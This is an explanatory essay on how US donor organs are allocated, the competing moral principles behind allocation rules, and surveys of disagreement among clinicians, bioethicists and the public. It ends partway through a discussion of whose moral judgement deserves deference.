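# Whose moral theory should decide who gets a donor organ? Moral uncertainty and disagreement in organ allocation

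## What does an organ allocation rule decide, and on which principles?

Organ allocation means deciding which patient receives a donated organ. Surgeons routinely transplant kidneys, livers, hearts, lungs, pancreases and intestines, but there are not enough of them. Hospitals in the United States performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, although the number of deceased donors fell by 2.5% to 16,550, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). More than 109,000 Americans are on the waiting list, and about 12 die each day because of the shortage, as NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026) reported from federal figures. The list also turns over quickly, and Hart, Schladt and Snyder's *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* counted 167,230 people who were on it at some point in 2024.

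Any rule for allocating donor organs also decides who goes without. Clinicians, philosophers, patients and the public disagree about what the rule should be, but the people who run the system have to act anyway.

### What the law requires

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 banned the sale of organs and provided for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes US allocation policy. The Act requires the network to keep a national list of people who need organs, match organs to them by computer under established medical criteria, and help distribute organs equitably across the country, but it does not define "equitably". One contractor, the nonprofit UNOS, ran the network for four decades. Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model* describes how the federal government is now dismantling that arrangement.

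The Final Rule, the federal regulation that governs the network, is more specific. Its section *Allocation of organs*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires policies that rest on sound medical judgment, make the best use of organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, and promote patients' access to transplantation. Policies must rank patients from most to least medically urgent, with some latitude where technology such as dialysis can keep people alive. They may consider where a patient lives only as far as the other aims require. Best use, urgency and access can each favor a different patient, and the rule attaches no weights to them. The network's board has to set those weights for each type of organ, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services reviews the policies.

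### One liver, from donor to recipient

When a liver is donated after a death in hospital, the Final Rule permits it to go to a recipient named by whoever authorised the donation. Otherwise, the liver enters the general allocation system.

Before an allocation rule applies, transplant hospitals have already decided whom to put on their waiting lists. The National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies* lists the usual grounds for turning a liver patient away: severe infection, serious heart or lung disease, cancer outside the liver, and current alcohol or drug abuse. Most of these are predictions about survival. Excluding people for current drinking may also reflect a prediction, a judgement about responsibility, or both. Some patients never get this far because they cannot pay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation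 of Human Organs* warns that allocation can be scrupulously fair among people on a list even when access to the list is unjust. Hospitals also differ in whom they accept, so a patient refused by one programme can sometimes get a transplant through another, as ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) reports.

An organ procurement organisation, one of 55 regional bodies that recover organs, then enters the liver into a national computer system, which removes patients whose blood type or body size rules them out and ranks the rest. For adults, the order depends mainly on distance from the donor hospital and on the MELD score, which uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die while waiting. OPTN chose to rank liver patients by urgency and kidney patients, most of whom can live on dialysis, mainly by waiting time.

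Blood tests do not capture every danger to a patient, so hospitals can request exception points that move some patients up the list, such as some with liver cancer. Since 2019 a national review board has handled these requests to try to make the decisions consistent. The National Academies noted that hospitals made fewer requests for non-white children, so exceptions meant to correct the formula may introduce bias.

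Finally, the surgeons treating the top-ranked patient must decide quickly whether to take this liver. If they decline, the offer moves down the list, often without the patient knowing. The Final Rule protects their right to decline, and they use it very unevenly. A kidney specialist told ABC News of a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a kidney. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026) follows Katherine Screws, who waited three years and then received a transplant within weeks of joining a different hospital's list. Hart and colleagues report that 11.6% of livers and 29.3% of kidneys recovered in 2024 went unused.

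Procurement organisations sometimes allocate an organ out of sequence, giving it to someone other than the next patient on the official ranking, often to keep it from going to waste. At the direction of federal regulators, the network settled on a definition of out-of-sequence allocation in June 2025 so that it could track the practice.

The decision system for this one liver consists of a board, a formula, a review panel, a procurement organisation and several hospitals, and each part involves a choice about who should come first.

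### Eight principles and the theories behind them

An allocation principle is a single basis for ranking patients. A moral theory is a general account of what is right, which supports some of these principles and implies how much weight each should get. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) contains what is probably the best-known list of principles, grouped by the value behind each.

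Utilitarians want the largest total of well-being, so they tend to favour principles about benefit. The simplest is to save the most lives, which does not require comparing one person's life with another's. One organ usually saves one person, but the principle matters when one patient needs several, because a heart, lungs and a liver given to one person could have saved three. The principle of greatest benefit gives the organ to whoever will gain the most years of life. If a year of life is good, more years are better, which is hard to deny. The two principles can conflict, since saving one 20-year-old for 60 years adds more years of life than saving three 70-year-olds for 10 years each, but saves fewer people. One objection to both is that a total ignores who receives the benefit, so an extra year counts the same for someone who has already had 80 as for someone who has had 20. Many utilitarians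 would also count quality of life, usually through quality-adjusted life-years. One scale that Britain's health service has used treats ten years with moderately impaired mobility as equal to 8.5 healthy years, and a person who is used to a wheelchair might reasonably disagree.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Who counts as worst off depends on the period measured. If it is the person in the most danger now, the organ goes to the sickest first. Most people feel drawn to rescue somebody who is about to die, but a very sick patient may gain little, and liver transplants work less well in the sickest. If it is the person who has had the least life, the organ goes to the youngest first. Defenders point out that this differs from ranking by race or sex, because everyone who is 65 was once 25. Applied strictly, however, this rule puts a two-month-old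 ahead of a 20-year-old, which seems wrong to Persad and colleagues.

A heart can't be divided, so for egalitarians equal treatment has to mean equal chances of getting one. A lottery provides exactly that. It needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt, but it would give a patient who stands to gain four months the same chance as one who stands to gain 40 years. Ranking by waiting time has been treated as "a natural lottery", in the American Thoracic Society's phrase, and the date a patient joined the list is easy to check. But people with money, information and free time join the list sooner.

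Two more principles depend on what patients have done. Reciprocity gives priority to people who have already given something. US kidney policy, for example, counts having been a living donor, which is a serious sacrifice for someone else's health. Extending this to healthy habits or general good conduct, however, would require somebody to investigate patients' lives. Personal responsibility moves people down the list if they knowingly risked their own organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents one argument for it as serious: risk-takers add to demand, so without some adjustment careful people lose organs through other people's choices. The philosopher Stephen Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning can also favour risk-takers. If smokers die younger and so use fewer resources overall, careful people impose a cost, and smokers should move up. His case concerned money, but it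 could carry over to organs. Dividing responsibility for a failed liver among choice, addiction, genes and circumstance is also a practical problem, including for egalitarians who object only to inequalities of luck and so have some sympathy with the principle.

Contractualism fits none of these groups neatly. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The test is to compare individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them up, which favours whoever has most at stake. This gives less guidance when every candidate will die without the organ, and contractualists have defended both lotteries and saving the greater number. Norman Daniels used a related argument to favour the young. He argued that prudent people who had to spread life-saving care over their own lifetimes would keep more of it for their early years, to improve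 their chances of growing old.

The match between theory and principle is loose throughout. A utilitarian could defend a queue if queues kept the public willing to donate.

### The complete lives system and its critics

Persad and colleagues concluded that a just system must combine several principles because none is enough alone. They held that a principle can be included if it only leaves out relevant considerations, but not if it counts irrelevant ones. For that reason, they rejected two of the principles that US policy relies on most.

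The objection to waiting time was that wealth and connections affect a patient's place in the queue; well-off patients, for example, join several waiting lists. The objection to treating the sickest first was more fundamental. Giving a liver to the patient closest to death makes sense if another will turn up for the patient whose disease is still progressing. But when organs are always short, saving that second patient later means denying a liver to someone else. On this argument, how ill a person happens to be on the day an organ arrives is morally arbitrary.

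They kept youngest first, prognosis (their name for saving the most life-years), saving the most lives, a lottery for near ties and, in public health emergencies only, priority for people whose work saves others. The aim is for more people to live through all the stages of a life. They modified youngest first so that priority peaks between roughly 15 and 40, arguing that adolescents have received care and education, and formed plans, that an early death would waste. They called the result a framework and did not specify how much weight each principle should get.

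The main published reply was *Complete Lives in the Balance*, by the philosophers Kerstein and Bognar (2010). On treating the sickest first, they argued that the needs of future patients compete with present need but do not make it irrelevant. They also found that two justifications for giving priority by age conflict. If the young come first because they have had the least life, infants should have the highest priority. The other justification, that everyone passes through every age, fails for infants who die, because they never reach the favoured years.

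Their most practical objection was that the system goes silent when its principles conflict. Suppose a heart and a set of lungs could give one 18-year-old another 52 years, or give two other 18-year-olds two years each. Prognosis favours the one, and saving the most lives favours the two. Kerstein and Bognar proposed a baseline for such conflicts: work out the ratio by which each principle favours its preferred group, and follow the larger ratio. Between one person for 11 years and five people for two years each, life-years favour the one by 11 to 10, lives favour the five by 5 to 1, and the five win. In algebraic terms this is the same as choosing the group with the larger product of lives saved and total years gained, since

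y₁/y₂ > n₂/n₁ exactly when n₁y₁ > n₂y₂,

where n is the number of people in a group and y their combined extra years.

In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied that the complete life does give guidance. They said the organs should go to the 18-year-old who can reach 70, because neither of the others can have a complete life. Against the ratio method, they gave a case in which it would favor saving 80 people for a week each over saving two people for 30 years each. On present need, they said their critics had simply assumed that the sickest patient has the greatest need.

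That last answer makes the dispute about the meaning of "need" but does not settle it, and it does not refute Kerstein and Bognar's narrower point that imminent death counts for something. The critics were right that there is a gap in guidance, and their own formula shows how much one must accept to fill it in a particular way. Both sides accept that allocation needs several principles, but they have no agreed way to weigh them.

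### Uncertain facts, uncertain morals, and disagreement

A committee that decides to give hearts to the sickest patients first still has to determine who is sickest. US policy now sorts adult heart patients into six levels, largely by the treatments they are receiving. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes an alternative score based on five laboratory values and four devices. The new score distinguished patients by their risk of death better than the six levels did, scoring 0.807 against 0.693 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Using it would have moved 67% of actual recipients down the ranking. Both methods apply the same principle, and the uncertainty about which to use is factual, so better data can reduce it.

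A committee member could know every patient's prognosis exactly and still be unable to decide whether a heart should go to the patient nearest death or to the one who would gain the most years. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, and more medical tests would not resolve it.

Moral disagreement differs from moral uncertainty. Persad and colleagues and Kerstein and Bognar hold opposite views on sickest first, and neither side sounds unsure. A disagreement is reasonable when informed and sincere people reach different moral conclusions. People can disagree without any of them being in doubt, and a person deciding alone can still be in doubt. Research answers the factual question, but a doubtful person needs a way to act on divided convictions, and a divided group needs a way to reach one decision.

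### Why no ranking is neutral

Leaving the matter to medicine would not avoid these choices if, as Persad and colleagues argue, "medical need" cannot be a purely clinical standard. Doctors can use a test to estimate how long a patient is likely to live, but deciding how much that should matter takes a moral judgment.

An allocation score ranks patients by a weighted sum of their characteristics, and the United States now ranks lung candidates this way. Suppose patient A scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for expected benefit, while patient B scores 0.4 and 0.7. If urgency has a weight of w and benefit a weight of 1 − w, patient A comes first when w is above 4/9, or about 0.44, and patient B when it is below. Equal weights therefore favour A, while ignoring urgency sets w to zero and favours B. A lottery gives no weight to either characteristic, which is also a view about how much they matter.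 A committee that judges case by case also applies weights, if it is consistent, even though nobody has written them down.

The weight a rule gives to a medical fact can also affect how organs are distributed among social groups. In 1989 the US kidney scheme began to give more weight to immune-system compatibility between donor and recipient, and the share of transplants going to African Americans fell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people thought this inequitable, even though the cause was not overt discrimination. Revisions in the 1990s reduced the emphasis on matching, and Persad and colleagues objected that poorer matches save fewer lives.

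## Where do clinicians, philosophers and the public disagree?

Researchers who ask people how to share out scarce treatments have usually asked one group at a time. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) put the same questions to lay people, general practitioners, medical students and other health workers in Switzerland.

### The Swiss survey

Between December 2013 and May 2014, 1,267 people completed the online questionnaire. A market research panel supplied a sample that matched German-speaking Switzerland by age and sex. Most of the GPs worked in the cantons of Zurich and Lucerne.

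Respondents all considered the same case, in which 100 donated kidneys become available each year, 500 people need one, and a team of consultants has to decide who gets them. Any kidney would suit any patient. Respondents rated nine allocation principles from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just), and the researchers took a rating of 5 or more to mean that the respondent judged the principle fair.

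Among lay people, 83.8% thought sickest first was fair and 69.5% thought the same of ranking by waiting time. The GPs' top principle was prognosis, which here meant giving kidneys to the patients whom a transplant would keep alive longest, and 79.7% of them thought it fair. But 74.5% of the GPs also thought sickest first was fair, and the margins of error around those two figures overlap, so the GPs did not clearly prefer prognosis. The public and the GPs differed more clearly over waiting time, which split the GPs.

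Respondents also had to name the one fairest principle. Lay people chose "sickest first" by a wide margin, while GPs preferred a combination of "youngest first", prognosis and a lottery.

A medical background predicted people's answers better than their sex, age, religion, politics or health did. After adjusting for those factors, Krütli and colleagues found that a GP's odds of calling prognosis fair were 3.35 times a lay person's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 79.7% approval among GPs means odds of about 3.9 to 1. Dividing by 3.35 gives lay people odds of about 1.2 to 1, or roughly 54% approval. This is an approximation because it ignores the adjustments, but it suggests that GPs were much less than three times as likely as lay people to call prognosis fair.

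The GPs' answers also depended on the resource, while lay people gave much the same answers for kidneys, hospital beds in a flu epidemic and hip replacements. For hips, 84% of GPs approved of sickest first and 63.7% approved of prognosis, possibly because the person with the worst hip often has the most to gain, so need and benefit favour the same patient. With organs, the sickest patient may gain the least. If this explains the GPs' answers, they weren't committed to outcomes above everything else, and they turned to prognosis when putting the sickest first seemed to sacrifice too much benefit.

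Persad and colleagues reject both of the public's favourite principles as unjustifiable. GPs preferred a combination of principles that amounts to a cut-down version of the complete lives system, so they were closer to these philosophers than the public was. But neither GPs nor lay people thought a lottery was fair as the only principle.

There are two problems with treating this as a finding about ethicists. The questionnaire described the sickest as those who need an organ most urgently, while Persad and colleagues mean those who will die soonest without one, which is narrower. The survey also had no separate group of ethicists and used Persad and colleagues' article to represent the profession. That could be misleading, as Switzerland's own organ regulation suggests. The government used a report by an ethicist, Beat Sitter-Liver, as a foundation for the regulation, which puts medical urgency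 first and expected benefit second. Waiting time counts only when patients tie on both.

The sample was also self-selected, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to poorer countries, or even to other rich ones. Respondents might have answered differently with more time to think. For organ allocation, GPs are a poor substitute for transplant doctors because they look after patients before and after a transplant but don't choose between candidates for a kidney.

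### Bioethicists in the United States

Eight years later, *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States, about 48% of those contacted. Respondents had to have presented at the field's main annual conference in 2021 or 2022, or belong to a bioethics training programme. Persad co-wrote the survey.

Most respondents did not share Persad's view of age. When asked at what age it is most important to prevent someone from dying, about 63% said it is equally important at any age. In *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, a commentary on the survey, Gregg (2024) notes that the American public instead favours younger patients for ventilators and vaccines. The two groups disagree more about paying people for organs to increase the supply. About half of the public thinks this is permissible, compared with 15% of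 bioethicists.

The public agrees with Persad and colleagues about favoring the young, but most of the surveyed bioethicists do not. In Switzerland, lay people had no clear view either way on "youngest first", while GPs solidly supported it. These surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and findings about ventilators may not apply to kidneys. Still, "the ethicists' position" is a risky phrase when the best-known ethical framework conflicts with the views of most surveyed bioethicists on whether to favor the young.

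The bioethicists' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. On another question, about which patients should be eligible for an expensive treatment, 71% said it was permissible to consider both how long and how well a patient would live afterwards, 9% would allow only length of life, 8% only quality, and 12% neither. So 80% would allow length of life to count. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% of them must have said that length of life may count and also that a death matters equally at any age.

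A person could hold both views. Someone might think that a treatment has to bring enough benefit to justify its cost, and also that no death is a smaller loss than another. Or they might object to using age itself but accept a forecast of survival, since some 70-year-olds will outlive some 40-year-olds. But the survey's wording probably contributed to the result. Leah Pierson, who led the survey, suspects that people who couldn't choose between a 25-year-old, a ten-year-old and a one-year-old picked "equally important" as the closest option to "unsure". Pierson thinks a yes-or-no question about whether age matters would have produced a much lower figure.

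In another commentary, *Does It Matter That Surveyed Bioethicists Are Not Similar to Patients in Clinical Ethics Consultations*, Lo (2024) points out that the survey's criteria excluded all but a small fraction of the about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants in US hospitals. Those who work in religious hospitals or colleges could easily have been excluded. Few respondents were conservative, very religious or non-white. Lo mainly worries that the survey underestimates strong opposition to abortion and assisted dying, but the underrepresentation of these groups could also distort its results on scarce treatments.

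Bioethicists differ from both clinicians and the public, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (2024). However, some bioethicists are also practising doctors or nurses.

### Disagreement within each group

People within each of these groups also disagree with one another. About one in six Swiss lay people did not call "sickest first" fair, and about three in ten did not call waiting time fair. A fifth of the GPs did not approve of using prognosis, even though it was their group's most favoured criterion.

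Some evidence suggests that lay people agree, at least about general principles. Furnham and colleagues (2020), in *Preferences for scarce medical resource allocation*, asked 515 people to rank eight principles. Saving the most lives and treating the sickest first ranked highest, while reciprocity and a lottery ranked lowest. Respondents were fairly unanimous, and their backgrounds made little difference.

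The researchers in that study compared the public's ranking with published recommendations rather than with a survey of experts. Ezekiel Emanuel, who helped develop the complete lives system, had published these recommendations for the COVID-19 pandemic with colleagues earlier that year. They aim for the greatest benefit and use a lottery between patients with similar prospects. The public's strong support for saving lives broadly fits the first aim, but its strong support for helping the sickest and its dislike of lotteries do not fit the recommendations. The comparison shows that one influential set of recommendations differs from public opinion, but not how experts in general would have ranked the eight principles.

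People who agree on principles may still disagree when they have to choose between patients. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney and why. Participants gave different weights to the same facts about a patient. They also reached their decisions in different ways, some using rules of thumb to simplify the choice. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each approach is, but they suggest that two people who both rank "sickest first" as their top principle could still give the same kidney to different patients.

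Patients waiting for kidneys seem closer to the public than to the philosophers. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* summarises earlier research in which patients gave priority to waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life, and notes that these can conflict with getting the most benefit from each organ. Patients have a stake in the answer, since someone who has spent six years on dialysis benefits if waiting time counts, but that doesn't make them wrong.

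Clinicians, philosophers and the public each disagree among themselves about whether personal responsibility should affect a patient's priority. Most of the debate has been about livers and alcohol, but Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) discuss kidneys in *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* In a 2021 survey of doctors in Norway, a substantial minority favoured using patients' lifestyle choices to set priorities. In Switzerland, GPs were split over whether to favour patients whose illness was not their own fault, and lay people were unenthusiastic.

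Respondents' politics clearly affected their answers to that question. They placed themselves on an 11-point scale from left to right, and each step to the right raised the odds of calling the principle fair by 13%, so the odds were about 3.4 times as high at the far right as at the far left. The odds of approving a lottery fell across the scale, and at the far right they were a little over a quarter of those at the far left.

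### Why the groups differ

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different beliefs about medicine. The Swiss case did not say how long the sickest patients would live with a new kidney, so respondents had to guess. A GP who expects very sick patients to do badly after a transplant could rate putting the sickest first lower than someone who has the same values but imagines that a transplant restores anybody to health.

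Krütli and colleagues suggest that GPs favour prognosis because they have the knowledge and experience to estimate it. But experience can't fully explain the preference, because medical students have much less of it, yet their odds of calling prognosis fair were 5.77 times a lay person's, at least as high as the GPs'. Medical school may teach people to think about outcomes, or it may attract people who already do, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two. The researchers also predict that better-informed lay people would favour waiting lists less, but that most groups would still reject the philosophers' case against sickest first. They did not test this, though it would be useful to do so.

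Another explanation is that people have different duties. A doctor owes loyalty to their own patient, while whoever writes an allocation rule has to consider everyone on the waiting list and everyone who will join it later. A surgeon who accepts a heart for a dying patient may be doing what that patient is owed, even if the heart would have given a stranger in another city ten more years.

This explains many arguments inside hospitals well, but not the Swiss result. If loyalty to individual patients had shaped the GPs' answers, they should have favoured rescue more than the public did, but they favoured it less. This may be because the questionnaire asked everyone to advise a team with 100 kidneys to distribute, which put the GPs in the position of rule-writers. They might have answered differently about a patient they had treated for 15 years.

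In *It's not necessarily science based*, Jenkins, Hardman and colleagues (2026) interviewed people involved in heart and lung transplants in the UK about how clinicians decide whether to accept an organ. They had found little earlier work on the subject. The quotation in their title suggests that evidence alone doesn't settle these decisions. But whether to use a particular heart is a different question from who has the strongest claim to it. Surgeons who differ in how much risk they will accept could still agree completely about who should receive the heart.

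The form of the question also affects the results. When the Swiss GPs rated principles one at a time, prognosis, sickest first and the combination, which 72.6% thought fair, received nearly equal support. When they could choose only one, the combination was clearly the most popular. People can accept several principles and still prefer one, so a researcher could report either consensus or division from the same respondents, depending on the question. The list of options matters too. Saving the most lives ranked near the top when Furnham and colleagues offered it, but it was not among the nine principles offered to the Swiss respondents.

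A real conflict of values remains. The strongest evidence is in the American survey, where bioethicists' general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues. Bioethicists have similar training and read much the same literature, so ignorance of the arguments is an unlikely explanation. The Swiss results on politics are weaker evidence. People on the right may hold patients more responsible because they value responsibility more, or because they believe people have more control over their health, which is a factual belief that evidence could change. The Swiss question reduces this problem because it described patients as at fault or not, and left respondents to decide only whether fault should count.

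### Telling a factual dispute from a moral one

Suppose two doctors disagree about which of two patients should get a donor liver. One patient will probably die within a week without it. The other is stronger and can wait several months. Dr Meyer wants to give the liver to the first patient, and Dr Sato to the second.

We can find out what Meyer and Sato disagree about by asking what each expects to happen. Meyer thinks the first patient would live 12 years with the new liver, and Sato thinks three. Both think the second patient would live 14. Good records on similar patients might then show that the first patient can expect to live four years. If Meyer now agrees to give the liver to the second patient, the dispute was factual and is settled. If Meyer says that a person who will die this week has the stronger claim, even though the other patient would live ten years longer with the liver,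 the dispute is moral.

A colleague can run this test without waiting for the records by asking Meyer, "If you were sure it was only four years, would you still choose the first patient?" and asking Sato what to do if both patients would live 14 years. Sato may well say that the first should have the liver, because the second can wait for another. If so, both doctors care about urgency and benefit, but they disagree about how much benefit should outweigh urgency. Meyer might switch to the second patient only if the first would gain less than two years, while Sato would switch at anything below ten. The gap between these thresholds measures their moral disagreement, and an allocation score turns this kind of disagreement into a weight.

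This test can miss moral choices that look like factual ones. If the doctors agree to go by "the best outcome", they still have to decide whether that means survival after one year or after ten, and whether years in poor health count in full. Two honest statisticians could rank the same patients differently because they answered those questions differently.

In practice, clinicians can also use the same word for factual and moral reasons. Transplant centres often consider a patient's "adherence", or whether the person takes medicines and keeps appointments as advised. Adherence has no accepted definition or measure, and *Should Adherence to Medical Recommendations Be a Requirement for Kidney Transplant Candidacy?* describes wide differences in how centres assess it and what they do with the result. Two centres might turn away a patient who has missed many dialysis sessions, and both might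 record the reason as "poor adherence". Staff at the first might expect the patient to skip the drugs that prevent rejection, and so to lose the kidney, while staff at the second might feel that a scarce kidney should go to somebody who has tried harder. Research showing that kidneys last just as long in patients like this one would remove the first centre's reason for refusing, but not the second's.

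## Does any group's moral judgement deserve deference?

Deference means acting on another person's judgement instead of one's own. If Dr Meyer and Dr Sato agree on every prognosis but want to give the liver to different patients, they could defer to someone with better moral judgement. Some people argue that philosophers should have this role, while others favour clinicians or patients.

### Three kinds of expertise

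A transplant committee could mean several things by "expert". It might want someone who knows the medical facts, such as how long a new liver usually lasts. It might want someone skilled in moral argument, who notices when a rule has consequences its supporters would reject. Or it might want someone who knows which patient ought to get the organ.

In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) calls people who are skilled at argument "weak" moral experts and people who know the right answer "strong" ones. A weak expert can show what follows from a premise. For example, if organs should go to whoever would gain the most years of life, a 30-year-old will usually come before a 60-year-old. Only a strong expert could also tell an allocation committee whether that premise is true.

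Deferring to someone about facts is rarely controversial, even when the conclusion is a moral one. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath gives the example of a student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows what each of them did. McGrath calls it pure moral deference when someone who already has all the facts adopts another person's moral view. Her example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but is a vegetarian because his wife told him meat is immoral. This seems odd, though nobody would find it odd if he trusted her better sense of direction and turned left. McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with pure moral deference, provided that moral questions have right answers, but it is difficult to know whom to defer to.

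### The case for philosophers

In the mid-twentieth century many leading philosophers denied that they had any moral guidance to give. C. D. Broad wrote that telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's job. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgements expressed attitudes and so could not be true or false.

Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) challenged this view. If a society's moral code were perfect and undisputed, a good person could simply follow it. Where the code is flawed or incomplete, that person has the difficult task of gathering information, deciding what is relevant, combining it with a moral position and watching for their own bias. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should therefore reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

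Singer was also answering Gilbert Ryle, who had argued that an honest man isn't an expert at anything, because knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it. Singer replied that honesty is often simple, but that people need to think when it conflicts with charity. Such conflicts are common in organ allocation. Almost everyone cares about both rescuing the dying and doing the most good, but caring about both doesn't settle who should get the only available liver when those aims favour different patients.

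In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), Singer describes much of his later work as trying to show that people's moral beliefs conflict with one another. A surgeon might say that the sickest patient always has the strongest claim, but refuse to operate on patients too sick to survive. A philosopher can point out that this surgeon already takes benefit into account. The surgeon could then accept benefit as a second principle, or start operating on those patients. The philosopher shows that the surgeon has to choose but leaves the choice to the surgeon, who can therefore learn from the argument without deferring to anybody.

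*The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) argues that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, although this helps in relatively few cases. Blumenthal-Barby, Aas and colleagues, in *The Place of Philosophy in Bioethics Today*, point out that common practice is a poor guide, since professionals once widely considered eugenic sterilisation ethical. They add that clinicians talk about patients' "interests" as if the word were clear, although philosophers have several competing theories of what it means. Whether three painful extra years are in a patient's interests could depend on which theory is right.

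*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers are hardly neutral about the value of their own training, and those surveyed disagreed about what moral expertise consists of.

### The case against philosophers

The most serious objection is that nobody has an independent way to check who is right. McGrath says people can test a weather forecaster by going outside and a cobbler by wearing the shoes. There is no similar test for choosing between Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. To decide which of them to trust about allocating hearts, a committee would have to use its own moral judgement, which is what it wanted help with. A committee with bad judgement would probably pick an expert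 who shared it.

McGrath thinks people can still get some evidence about whose moral judgement to trust. A committee member who has often disagreed with a colleague and later come round to the colleague's view has a reason to trust that colleague next time. Similarly, utilitarians can point out that Jeremy Bentham was early to take animal suffering seriously and John Stuart Mill was early to support women's rights. McGrath accepts that such a record would count in their favour, but says it would have to be compared with the records of other schools. The record is also of little use in deciding how to allocate organs. Critics have long objected that utilitarianism seems to permit killing one healthy person and using the organs to save five others. A utilitarian could reply that utilitarians are ahead of everyone else on this question too, but the historical record can't show whether that is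 true.

Disagreement among philosophers is another problem. Singer later listed the qualifications of a moral expert as logical skill, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories, relevant information and time to reflect. McGrath objects that an attentive student on an introductory course could meet all of these, and that professors who meet them contradict each other. Persad and colleagues and Kerstein and Bognar are well qualified by this standard, but they disagree about giving priority to the sickest patients.

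Training may not remove bias either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers as a "best case" for principled moral reasoning. The order in which the philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's.

David Archard has argued that moral theories rest on common-sense morality, which everybody has. If so, as Mintz-Woo puts the worry, philosophers may be wrong to claim moral judgement that the public lacks. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects this argument. It does seem flawed, since people can reason from shared beliefs to conclusions that most others have never considered.

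Archard also appeals to autonomy and democracy, and other philosophers value judging for oneself. Some of them hold that a person who does the right thing only because someone said so doesn't deserve full moral credit. A patient who needs a heart has little reason to care about the committee's moral credit, but the committee owes the patient's family an explanation. If a committee member can tell them only that a professor recommended the decision, they can't dispute the reasoning behind it.

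Committees therefore have good reason to ask philosophers what a proposed rule implies and whether it is consistent, but much less reason to let them choose the rule.

### Clinicians and their own patients

Clinicians know things that are hard to learn from a journal, such as how a frail patient copes with a second transplant or what a family experiences when an offer falls through. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley connect moral expertise with tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. McGrath similarly suggests that a bioethicist who has spent years on the ethics of research with children may be more reliable on that subject than almost anyone else, and that it hardly matters whether this comes from better moral judgement or better knowledge of the cases.

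The history of medicine gives some reason to be cautious about deference. Doctors once wrote medical ethics for other doctors. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public*, they lost much of that authority in the second half of the twentieth century, when critics exposed blind spots about the rights of patients, women, minorities and disabled people.

Loyalty can also distort a clinician's judgement. McGrath says it makes sense to defer when a personal stake has impaired one's view, and recalls Montaigne's advice to ask a passing stranger. Suppose surgeons at 12 hospitals each sincerely believe that their patient has the best claim to the next heart. At least 11 are wrong, and none can tell who from how sure they feel. A hospital's interests can also affect its staff's judgement. If it treats unusually sick patients, it gains from a rule that puts the sickest first,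 and its staff may sincerely come to think that rule is fair.

Clinicians' forecasts still have some value, but there is reason to have someone without a patient on the list check them. There is also reason to give less weight to a surgeon's view of who deserves an organ when one of the candidates is the surgeon's own patient.

### Patients, who bear the consequences

Living with a condition can teach patients things that others would struggle to learn, but it can also give them an interest in the outcome, or a view that doesn't represent other patients. Nelson, Moore and colleagues call this the paradox of experience in *Bioethics and the Moral Authority of Experience*.

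Stramondo (2023), in *Bioethics and the Power Asymmetry Contextualizing Experience*, objects that calling this a paradox implies the benefits and risks of experience are about equal. Stramondo, a bioethicist who uses a wheelchair, argues that the field already excludes disabled people, so extra suspicion of their testimony makes the exclusion worse. Non-disabled people also have an interest in keeping things as they are, but few people call it a conflict of interest. Bradley and Wasserman (2023) also defend experience in *The Benefits of Experience Greatly Exceed the Liabilities*.

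Stramondo's argument is convincing about quality of life. If an allocation formula discounts years lived with a disability, people with that disability should have a large say in the discount. The argument is less convincing about who should come first, because patients on a waiting list compete with each other, and the sickest and those who have waited longest would gain from different rules. A panel of patients would also leave out people who died waiting and people no hospital would put on the list.

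### When a surgeon and a philosopher disagree

Suppose a surgeon is 90% confident that the sickest patient should come first, and a philosopher is 10% confident. They agree on the medical facts, and each considers the other equally informed, intelligent and careful. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, but don't agree on how peers should respond to a disagreement.

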